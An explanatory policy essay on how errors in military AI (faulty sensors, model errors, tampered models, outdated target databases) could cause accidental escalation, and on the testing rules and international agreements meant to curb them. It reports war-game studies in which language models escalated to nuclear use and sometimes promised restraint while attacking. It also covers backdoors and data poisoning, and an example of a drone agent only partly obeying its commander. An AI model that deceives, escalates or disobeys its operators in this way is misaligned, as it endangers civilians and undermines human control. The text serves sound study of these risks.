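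An air-defence crew may have only seconds to decide whether an aircraft is a threat. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack. Iranian investigators said the crew had moved its unit without realigning the radar, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from a different direction. They said the crew then fired without getting an answer from its command centre. Canada, which lost many citizens in the crash, considered the investigation inadequate. If the Iranian account is right, a sensor error that a maintenance crew could have corrected on a quiet day became fatal because it occurred when Iran expected an attack.

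Fear of a fast opponent can also shorten the time for checks. If one government believes its rival's software can plan a strike in ten minutes, it may decide that an hour is too long to spend verifying a warning. Its rival then has the same reason to hurry, even if neither wants to attack.

### An accident that looks deliberate

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his agency had used a flawed method to locate the building, and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. This was largely a reference-data error, and as at Minab, the checks failed because they relied on outdated records.

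The Chinese government did not accept the explanation. Many people in China found it implausible that the world's most advanced military did not know where an embassy was. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and China suspended military contacts with the United States but did not retaliate militarily. The US government apologised and later paid $28 million for the damage to the embassy and $4.5 million to the victims' families.

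Every class of error can cause this kind of accident. A false GPS signal can send a drone across a border, and a model can label a neutral ship as hostile, either by mistake or because someone tampered with it.

A technology's reputation could also affect how others interpret an accident. The better a government claims its targeting software is, the less plausible it will seem that a strike on a hospital was an accident.

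### Distrust of one's own warnings

A government that stops trusting its warning system may ignore a real attack. After a month of false alarms from one radar, operators may wait for a second source before acting and lose the minutes they needed to respond.

The opposite reaction, a sudden loss of confidence in the system, is more dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers. Suppose leaders believe their system would detect 99% of attacks, then discover that someone has tampered with the model that interprets its data and lower their estimate to 70%. Their estimated chance of missing an attack has risen from 1% to 30%. They may put bombers in the air or move missiles out of their bases as a precaution. The other country has done nothing new, but its satellites will show what looks like preparation for war.

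Tampered models and satellite-signal errors are the most likely to cause this kind of distrust because they suggest deliberate interference. Jamming a warning satellite's data link for an hour could be a test, a prank by a patriotic hacker or the beginning of an attack.

An adversary might undermine trust in a military AI system just by claiming to have planted a backdoor in it. Since no inspection can rule out every backdoor, the victim would have to choose between continuing to use a system it no longer trusts and switching it off during a crisis.

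### Automated systems that react to each other

If two countries let software respond to each other's movements, a small error can grow without either government deciding anything. Suppose each system responds to the alert level it observes on the other side by setting its own 20% higher. After one full exchange, the original level has grown by a factor of

1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44,

and after ten exchanges by 1.44¹⁰ ≈ 38. If each system instead responds at 80% of the level it sees, the factor per exchange is 0.64, and after ten exchanges only about 1% of the original disturbance is left. The size of the first error therefore matters less than how strongly each side reacts to it.

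How quickly each side responds determines whether anyone can step in. If each exchange takes six hours because officers discuss every move, ten exchanges take two and a half days, but at one minute each they take ten minutes. Sensor errors and model errors are the most likely starting point, since a flock of birds or a mislabelled aircraft is enough to set off the first response.

A similar episode occurred in US stock markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs helped drive share prices down by several percent within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss before the market closed. The fall stopped after a futures exchange automatically paused trading in the main index future for five seconds, but no comparable authority could halt both sides at once in a crisis between states.

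No publicly known military crisis has begun with two automated systems reacting to each other. Shanahan found in 2025 that no nuclear-armed state seemed to intend to put AI directly into its formal decision procedures, which also suggests that the danger is still some way off for nuclear weapons. The danger could come sooner with drones and air defences at a disputed border, where both sides have reasons to automate.

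### What language models do in war games

Some researchers have let language models play the leaders of states to see whether they escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early experiment, tested five models from 2023. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The countries could choose among 27 actions, from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

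All five models escalated in some form, even from the neutral start, and often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most extreme behaviour came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. No sensible military would use such a model as an adviser, so its results are weak evidence of the risk from finished products.

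Rivera and colleagues measured escalation with a points system that gave −2 points for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear use. A country would need 30 de-escalating actions to offset the points from one nuclear strike. Any such scale involves a judgement about how much worse one action is than another. Different weights would change the models' average scores, but not the finding that some models used nuclear weapons.

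In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could promise restraint and attack.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never gave in or withdrew. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because people might consult such a tool when time is short.

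In 86% of Payne's games, at least one action was accidentally more severe than the one the model had chosen. The opponent then had to respond without knowing what had been intended, as China had to after the bombing in Belgrade.

These results are good evidence that current models do not automatically share the strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons that governments have shown since 1945. They do not provide a probability of war. The 95% comes from only 21 games, played by three models under one set of rules and instructions. A model also loses nothing if a simulated city is destroyed, and it may treat the exercise as a game to win or as a story that should become more dramatic.

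The models also had powers in these games that no government is known to have given them. A real adviser's recommendation would go to officials who might reject it, argue about it or consult their allies. But a fluent case for a strike might sway an official, and a simulation without people cannot measure how often that would happen.

People also escalate in war games, so human players are a useful comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how language models and more than 100 national-security experts responded to the same fictional US–China crisis. Their overall patterns of choices were similar, but the models differed from the experts in particular actions and in strategic tendencies. However, the experts knew that nobody would die in the game, so their choices may not match what they would do in a real crisis.

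Researchers would learn more about undetected errors by putting a false report among true ones and counting how often teams with and without AI notice it before they act. Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne set out to test this.

### How likely is accidental escalation?

The danger is arguably small. People kept the known near misses from escalating, including the boarding of the Chinese ship and the false Soviet missile alarm of 1983. A government also has strong reasons not to start a war with a nuclear power over a single incident, even if it suspects the incident was deliberate.

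On 9 March 2022, in peacetime, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, a country it has fought several wars with. The missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and damaged property but killed nobody. India said nothing publicly for two days and then blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three officers for not following procedures. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not fire back.

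An earlier false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo also ended without violence. In 1993, the United States said that the container ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it, and it spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious, and the United States did not apologise. The intelligence was wrong even though no chatbot was involved. But the two governments had weeks to negotiate an inspection, whereas in 2026 armed personnel were about to board.

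Better analysis could also prevent some crises. Software that linked every claim in a report to its source would have let a reader of the 2026 report check "nuclear components" directly against the line in the manifest. A second tool could have searched for harmless uses of the same item. Humans also misread manifests. An AI system that made half as many mistakes would reduce the danger if people checked its work as carefully as before and did not write many more reports because of it.

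The record of past near misses is weak evidence that the risk of war is low, because the record is incomplete and small. Governments keep many incidents secret, and the ship case became public only because people talked to journalists. Even if there had been 20 serious near misses and none had led to war, the risk of war per incident could still be as high as 14%, by the same 95% confidence standard that testers use for a model with no observed failures.

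The volume of AI-assisted work is growing quickly too. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of these were probably about routine office work. Still, suppose that a military produces 200 false reports about a nuclear-armed rival each year, that 5% of them lead to preparations for an operation, that officials stop 95% of those operations in time, and that 2% of the rest end in an armed clash. The expected number of clashes is

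200 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year,

or about one in a century. An observer would see officials catch nearly every mistake and could fairly conclude that the safeguards work. If the number of false reports grew tenfold and nothing else changed, there would be one clash every ten years on average. The inputs are invented, and nobody has good data for any of them, which is the main reason why experts can look at the same near misses and disagree so widely.

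The calculation also treats every year as equally dangerous. Pakistan's restraint in 2022 came in a quiet period, after a single missile that carried no warhead. If the same missile had arrived during a border war, with Pakistani forces on alert and their radios jammed, Pakistan's leaders would have had more reason to believe it was an attack and less time to check. A technical error alone is therefore unlikely to start a war between two nuclear powers in a calm period. It is more dangerous when the two sides already expect to fight. The false report about the Chinese ship, for example, reached US forces in the middle of a war.

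## Which measures inside a military address each class of error?

Officers with minutes to decide cannot retest a model or photograph a thousand buildings again, so a military has to arrange most of its checks before a crisis. The checks it needs depend on where the false information enters. Retraining a model does not correct errors in a database, for example, and doing both does not stop a false GPS signal.

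### Model errors

In *operational testing*, the soldiers who will use a system try it in conditions close to combat, ideally under testers who do not report to the developer. Such tests can expose errors that tests on the developer's own images would miss, such as errors with launchers under camouflage nets. They are poor at showing that a failure is rare, because that takes thousands of trials, and they miss conditions nobody thought to test. Browne and Bailey accept that extensive testing can delay deployment but consider the delay worthwhile because a failure in combat can be far worse.

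Monitoring continues the testing after deployment. Suppose a model was 95% accurate in tests, and each month analysts establish the true identity of 100 randomly chosen objects that it has classified. If they raise an alarm when the model got 11 or more wrong, a model that is still 95% accurate will set it off about 1% of the time, and one that has dropped to 85% will set it off about 90% of the time. In a war, analysts may struggle to confirm even 20 objects a month, and with a sample that small, an alarm with a similar false-alarm rate would catch the same drop only about a third of the time.

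In March 2026, the Pentagon asked industry for software that would continuously test models on tasks from particular missions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*.

A military can also restrict a model to conditions in which it has performed well. For example, if a vehicle classifier is right 95% of the time on bare ground and 50% of the time in snow, and snow covers 2,000 of 10,000 vehicles, it makes 400 mistakes on bare ground and 1,000 in snow. If the software does not label snow-covered vehicles, it avoids the 1,000 mistakes, but analysts have to examine 2,000 more pictures. At two minutes each, that takes about 67 hours, and the analysts will make some mistakes too. The restriction also works only for conditions that someone has listed and that the software can detect.

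Kreps proposes a different kind of limit, based on the model's confidence. A high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would require human review, and a low one would require more intelligence. Common thresholds would stop allied units from acting differently on the same score. But the rule is reliable only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. With the overconfident program in the Air Force test, the rule could have authorised immediate action on detections that were mostly wrong.

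### Tampered models

Because no inspection can rule out every backdoor, the main defence is to control who can alter a model and its training data. A military can vet the companies and people who supply them, record where each dataset came from, and store a digital fingerprint of the approved model. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's parameters, and it changes if anyone alters even one of them. It cannot reveal tampering that happened before approval.

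A second team can check the labels on training pictures. Suppose the bribed contractor from the earlier example mislabels 200 of 100,000 pictures, and the team relabels a random 2% of them. The chance that its sample includes none of the 200 is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

The team will probably find about four of the attacker's mislabeled pictures. But if 1% of the other labels are accidental errors, the sample will also contain about 20 of those, and the two kinds will look much the same. The team will discover the attack only if someone compares the mislabeled pictures and notices the white stripe.

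These controls reduce the number of possible suppliers and slow down updates, since each new version needs approval. Ukraine could not have updated Delta as quickly as it did if each version had needed a month of checks. Banning suppliers from hostile countries is quicker, but a model from a trusted company can still learn from poisoned documents on the public internet.

### Reference-data errors

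Software can give every database entry an expiry date and block its use for strikes after that date. This is stricter than flagging old entries, because the entry stays blocked until someone checks it against new evidence. Suppose a database holds 100,000 sites, entries expire after two years, and a review takes 20 minutes. Analysts would then have to review 50,000 entries a year, which would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly the working time of ten people. If 1% of sites change their use each year, no entry would have more than about a 2% chance of being outdated.

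The rule fails if reviewers extend the date without looking at new evidence, as may have happened at Minab. It would also miss a barracks that became a clinic the week after a check. In wartime, cloud or a shortage of satellites may prevent new photographs, so commanders would probably want the power to override an expired date. The software could require the commander's name and a reason for each override.

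*Source tracing* links each entry to the photographs and reports behind it. If an agency withdraws a report, software can find every target that depended on it. A reader can also see whether five entries rest on five sources or on one. The links take time to record, and some users may not have clearance to see a secret source. Tracing also cannot show that a source is right.

Merging databases is a more ambitious solution. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the Defense Logistics Agency wants a single authoritative source for its supply data instead of several systems. For targets, a single source would prevent a correction from staying in one system without reaching the others, as happened with the analyst's note about Minab. But every user would also receive any remaining mistake, with no second database to check it against. A merged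 database should therefore keep conflicting reports and show them to the user.

### Sensor and satellite-signal errors

A second, independent sensor and signal authentication help people notice a false signal, but a shared fault can cause errors in both sensors, and authentication does not stop jamming. The second sensor also adds cost, and its weight can shorten a small drone's range.

A military also needs *fallback modes*, which determine what a system does once an input can no longer be relied on. A drone whose GPS position disagrees with its inertial position might stop searching for targets and fly home on inertial navigation alone. If a ship's friend-or-foe system fails, its crew might have to get confirmation by voice before firing. On USS Gettysburg, such a rule could have given someone on the radio a chance to identify the jets. But a cruise missile at 900 kilometres per hour covers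 7.5 kilometres during a 30-second voice check, so a crew may not have time for one.

An adversary can also trigger a fallback mode on purpose. If drones fly home whenever they are jammed, an adversary can end their mission with a cheap jammer. Designers can instead let a jammed drone continue with tasks that need less precision, such as observing a wide area, while blocking the release of weapons. Crews also have to practise with GPS and data links switched off. This takes time away from other training, but a backup that nobody has used for a year may fail when it is needed.

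### American rules on weapons and AI models

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing and further tests after changes to the system. It also requires weapons to be designed to end an engagement, or ask the operator for input, if they cannot complete it as intended. Its definition of a failure lists software errors, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes. The directive therefore covers model errors, tampering and false signals. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention outdated databases.

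Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out a larger gap in the directive, which does not cover decision-support systems. Software that recommends a target to an officer, as Maven does, is outside the directive, even though a drone that selected the same target itself would be covered. The laws of war and ordinary targeting procedures still apply to the officer.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that the directive also does not define which model updates are substantial enough to require another review. If a developer releases a version every four weeks and a full test takes six, each version is out of date before its test ends. The Pentagon would need a quick test for small changes and a rule for deciding which changes are small.

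Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), covers AI models more broadly, including those in decision support. A team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer must write a common framework for assessing models by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess all "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028, nearly two years after the Minab strike. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, so it should address model errors and some tampering. The section does not mention target databases or sensor reliability.

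The definition of a major system leaves another gap. It requires at least 500 users in the department each year, but the number of users is a poor measure of danger. An air-defence classifier used by 40 people on each of ten ships would have 400 users and could escape the mandatory assessment, even though one mistake could bring down an airliner.

Other sections of the act deal with tampering more directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a security policy that must address data poisoning (section 1512), security requirements for buying AI (section 1513) and a ban, which can be waived, on systems from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (section 1532). ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that the purchasing rules will give vendors a market incentive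 to build in security from the start. ARI lobbied for that provision and so has a reason to praise it, but the incentive is real if the Pentagon rejects insecure products.

The act is weaker on software that the military rents. Tech Policy Press' *The Good Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* criticises Congress for not addressing the spread of subscriptions in surveillance and targeting. A customer that rents software may have no right to examine the model or to keep using a version it has already tested.

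Section 1504 is the closest provision for errors in reference data. It sets up a working group to make data easier to exchange across the department, which could help notes like the one about Minab reach the right database. But the section does not require anyone to check whether an entry is still true.

### Speed as policy

In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and he wanted the newest commercial models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. In a speech that month, according to the Pentagon, he listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". He also announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive any requirement not set by law.

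That team belongs to the research and engineering branch. The chief AI officer, who leads the section 1533 assessments, has also reported to that branch since August 2025, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The same branch is therefore responsible for speeding up AI and for judging whether it is ready. The SWAT team cannot waive section 1533, because it is law, but it may be able to waive internal testing rules that require more than the law does.

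Independent testing has also lost staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, so the main loss is outside supervision. In section 1507, Congress barred the Pentagon from eliminating certain *red teams*, which test systems by attacking them to find weaknesses, without a formal certification to Congress.

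A GAO report from October 2026 shows that practice lags behind existing guidelines. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts and that 29 of the 64 steps in its plan were incomplete. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early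 stage, so these answers do not give a rate for the whole department.

Congress has discussed stricter rules but has not passed them. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which cannot write legislation, organised the hearing on 16 September 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026), where witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure human control. All five witnesses came from human-rights groups, research institutes or a university, and none from the Pentagon or its suppliers.

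The act for fiscal 2026 was still the newest in force that autumn. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense* reports that the House passed its bill for fiscal 2027 in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest over the war with Iran. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would clarify who is responsible but would not by itself correct any of the five classes of error. At Minab, humans had that authority and used it based on a false record.

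War on the Rocks also reports that the administration has refused to follow some recent instructions from Congress. If that continues, enforcing the deadlines in section 1533 may depend on whether Congress is willing to withhold money.

### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, including the decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Its requirements cover planning and training a model, security, suppliers and monitoring in use, so they address model errors and tampering best. Its data rules mainly concern data for building and testing models, although a project team could apply the same care to a target database.

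Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider Britain's 2024 guidance a stronger foundation than the American directive because it provides for certification and audits. They object that it is not a binding regulatory framework and does not settle how to validate models that keep changing. The guidance is partly binding within the ministry, because staff must follow the directive part of a Joint Service Publication. But it is an internal order, which the ministry can change without asking Parliament.

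NATO works mostly through shared principles. Its members agreed in 2021 that military AI should be lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and governable, and that they would try to reduce bias. The traceability principle could support source tracing, and the governability principle includes being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. But each member decides how to test its own systems.

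In 2025, NATO bought its own version of Maven for its operational headquarters. Shared software makes it easier for allies to work together, but a fault in it could mislead American and NATO staff at the same time. Kreps suggests an inexpensive check for joint exercises, in which several units receive identical inputs and compare their responses. This would expose differences in their thresholds and habits. It would not reveal a mistake that all the units made, so the organisers should include inputs with known right answers.

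### Proposals for better rules

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. One named person would be accountable for each engagement, and operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. Reviewing 1,000 targets at three stages, with ten minutes per review, would take 500 hours, or ten hours for 50 reviewers. There is time for this before a planned campaign, but probably not when launchers are moving. The reviews would catch many model errors if reviewers had fresh evidence, but they would do little about a false entry that everyone relied on.

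The IAPS memo also recommends preserving the model's written reasoning. This reasoning helps investigators, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The memo's research proposals are more useful against tampering and spoofed inputs, and it sensibly recommends more testing before the section 1533 framework is ready. None of its four recommendations specifically covers maintaining target databases.

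Browne and Bailey's readiness framework would make a system pass five separate gates: alignment with the commander's intent, evidence from testing, governance, data and human readiness. A system with excellent test results could still fail because its operators had no training. The governance gate includes version control, a way to switch the system off, and contracts that let the military inspect and update the model, which would help with rented software. But the data gate mainly covers training and test data. The framework also sets no numerical thresholds, so two honest assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

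Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, goes further and tries to measure control during a mission over AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Preventive measures include testing whether an agent understands orders as the operator meant them, and setting a budget for irreversible actions. Detective measures track six indicators, such as how far the agent's beliefs differ from the operator's. The lowest of the six becomes the overall score, from 0 to 1, so a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on another. Corrective measures restrict the agent as the score falls. It may take only reversible actions below 0.6, and it stops acting on its own below 0.2.

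In Sahoo's invented example, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an adversary feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target. Three drones treat the data as true but the commander does not, and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one of them only partly complies, and the score falls to 0.58. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs, and the software traces the false data to their source and flags that source for all eight drones. The mission returns to normal 22 minutes after the deception began.

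The example works because the commander already doubts the target. If the false data had also convinced the commander, the drones' beliefs would have matched the commander's, and that indicator would have stayed high. The score measures human control, not the accuracy of the information humans have. It could detect an agent that disobeys a well-informed officer, but it probably would not fall if an outdated database misled them both. No trials have yet supported the thresholds, so they are a starting point for experiments rather than a standard for buying weapons.

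### Learning from near misses

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly once cleared to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

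The US aviation authority responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

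A similar system would suit military AI because a fault may be too rare for any single unit to recognise. Suppose 50 units use the same software and each sees the same error once a year. Each unit may dismiss it as a one-off, but if they all reported it, a central office would receive about one report a week. The person reporting should include the records that investigators would need and state who noticed the error and how, so that engineers can classify it. The false report about the Chinese ship would have been an ideal case for this system, because officials stopped the operation and the evidence presumably survived.

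Aviation's experience also shows the limits of incident reporting. People report only what they notice, so the system would receive many more reports of lost GPS signals than of backdoors. Error rates cannot be calculated from the reports, since a rise may only mean that more people are reporting. A report also helps only if someone has to act on it. Before the failures at Dhahran, on USS Gettysburg and at Minab, someone knew of the problem, but nobody corrected it in time. Each report therefore needs a named official who must answer it by a deadline and can suspend the affected function.

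The main objection to reporting errors is that the reports could help an enemy. For example, an enemy who learns that a model misses snow-covered launchers will wait for snow. Even a secret database of reports would tempt spies, because it would collect the weaknesses of many systems in one place.

This is a strong argument against publishing the reports but a weak one against collecting them. Military aviation deals with much the same problem. After a crash, US forces usually conduct a safety investigation in which witnesses can speak in confidence, and they share its lessons with units that fly the same aircraft. A separate investigation gathers evidence for legal proceedings and the public. An AI reporting office could likewise keep the full record in a restricted system and send users a short instruction, such as "do not rely on vehicle labels in snow". The instruction could still leak,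 but without it, units would keep making the same mistake.

Confidentiality must not let anyone avoid responsibility for civilian deaths, so a military could follow aviation's example by protecting people who report a near miss but excluding serious harm and deliberate violations. It would also have to convince operators that the protection is real, because an analyst who expects a report to end her career will probably delete the chatbot's wrong answer instead of reporting it.

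The Pentagon does not yet systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases. GAO reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon, and recommended that all four require officials to do so. The agencies agreed. These lessons would mostly concern contracts and suppliers, so they could help against tampering, but they would not replace reports from operators.

### Do safeguards make a military slower or stronger?

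Hegseth said in his January speech, "Speed wins; speed dominates." His argument has some force, since useful technology has often reached troops late. Kreps recalls that early laser-guided bombs and naval networks spent years in limited roles because of lengthy testing and disputes between services. A country that waits for a perfect air-defence model may lose soldiers whom an imperfect one would have saved, and its rival may field an imperfect model first.

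The opposing argument is that unreliability makes a weapon less effective. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. GAO similarly argues that responsible practices allow faster adoption, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* adds that Western alliances depend on their legitimacy, so a country that carries out mistaken strikes can lose its partners' support. The article acknowledges that current human oversight cannot keep up with AI and recommends that allies redesign it, including by using AI to improve the checks.

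Which argument is right depends on whether a military is shorter of missiles or time. Suppose one targeting system proposes 100 targets an hour, of which 60% are real, and a second checks more carefully and proposes 50, of which 95% are real. If the military has plenty of missiles but only one hour, the fast system hits 60 real targets and the careful one about 48. If it has only 50 missiles, the fast system hits 30 and the careful one still hits about 48. The fast system also sends 40 missiles to wrong places in the first case and 20 in the second, while the careful one sends two or three in either case. Advanced missiles are expensive and slow to replace, so a long war is often closer to the case with few missiles. An attack in which enemy launchers will fire within the hour is closer to the case with little time.

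Many safeguards cause little or no delay in combat, because the work is done beforehand or takes very little time. For example, analysts can keep a database current in peacetime, and software can check a digital fingerprint in a second. Other safeguards do hold up a decision or a deployment, such as a second look at each target or a three-month field test. A military could reasonably shorten these for a system that shoots down incoming drones over open sea, but insist on them for one that recommends buildings in a town as targets.

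Hegseth's list of barriers includes test and evaluation as well as obstacles to sharing data. Removing those obstacles could have helped at Minab. Reducing testing would save time at first, but soldiers would discover some of the model's errors in combat.

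## What can states agree on when they cannot see each other's errors?

A government can test its own models and correct its own databases, but it usually cannot check whether a rival does the same. It can monitor an agreement only if a breach leaves traces that outsiders can record. False navigation signals leave such traces because airliners, satellites and ground stations pick them up. A badly tested classifier leaves none until something goes wrong, and inspectors who examined it closely enough to judge it could also learn how to deceive it. International texts on military AI therefore deal mostly with how armed forces behave, whom they warn after an accident and which decisions they leave to humans.

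### Rules against false navigation signals

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, has binding rules on interference. Its constitution requires members to operate their radio stations without causing harmful interference to others, and its Radio Regulations forbid false or misleading signals. Spoofing a civilian GPS receiver looks like a clear breach, but the constitution also leaves members their "entire freedom" over military radio installations. These installations have to prevent interference only so far as possible. Much of the interference near wars probably comes from military transmitters, so an accused government can argue that the exception covers it.

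The ITU also has little power to enforce its rules. A government can complain about interference to the Radio Regulations Board, whose 12 members can call on another government to stop it but cannot impose fines. In 2025, Baltic and Nordic countries complained to the ITU about interference from Russian territory.

Two other UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), deal with the users of the signals. In March 2025, they joined the ITU in a statement of concern about jamming and spoofing. The three agencies urged governments to protect the frequencies, report interference and keep older navigation aids in service as a backup. The IMO had already asked governments in 2021 to limit interference from their territory and to warn mariners about it. In October 2025, ICAO's assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for interference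 that breached the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.

Exposure seems to have done very little to change the accused states' behaviour. Swedish aircrews filed more reports of interference in the first eight months of 2025 than in 2023 and 2024 together, although neighbouring governments had publicly blamed Russia. North Korea jammed signals in South Korea several times between 2010 and 2016, drew protests from ICAO, and jammed them again in 2024. There was nothing to expose in Israel's case, because its military announced in October 2023 that it was restricting GPS in combat zones.

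Interference might have grown even faster in these cases without exposure. But a government that jams GPS to keep drones away from its refineries probably gains more than it loses by being condemned. Exposure has been more useful to potential victims, because an airline that knows where interference occurs can avoid relying on GPS there.

States might be more likely to agree to a narrower rule, under which a state that jams for its own defence would announce the area and the hours, much as it announces a missile test. Airlines could plan around the jamming, and outsiders could compare the announcement with their own maps of jamming. An enemy could learn something from the announcement about when the state expects an attack, though very little if it covered a whole region for a month.

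### Voluntary promises about military AI

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. It is not legally binding. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China, Russia and India had not. Endorsing states promise to test military AI throughout its life, train operators to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not have to show the results to anyone outside. A state could endorse the declaration and test nothing without anyone finding out, so the declaration is mainly useful as a standard that officials can cite within their own governments.

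A series of conferences called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) has produced similar texts. About 60 states supported the first, in The Hague in 2023, and 61 supported the second, in Seoul in 2024. The third summit, in A Coruña, was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Only 35 of the 85 governments there signed its closing document. China had supported the first text but not the second, and neither China nor the United States signed the third. The drop in support may have as much to do with strained relations between the United States and Europe as with the wording.

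More states support the UN General Assembly's texts. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Russia voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation feared the resolution would be a first step towards central, global control of a critical technology.

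The resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, and the Assembly asked the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs to write a factual summary of it. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend. The participants discussed targeting systems such as Maven, and their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia opposed anything binding, and the participants agreed only that more talks would be useful. The meeting was the UN discussion most relevant to technical errors in military AI, because it covered software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack by themselves.

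### The talks on autonomous weapons

Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could lead to a treaty. The convention dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States have discussed adding one on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier structure. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the laws of war, and the second would restrict other autonomous weapons.

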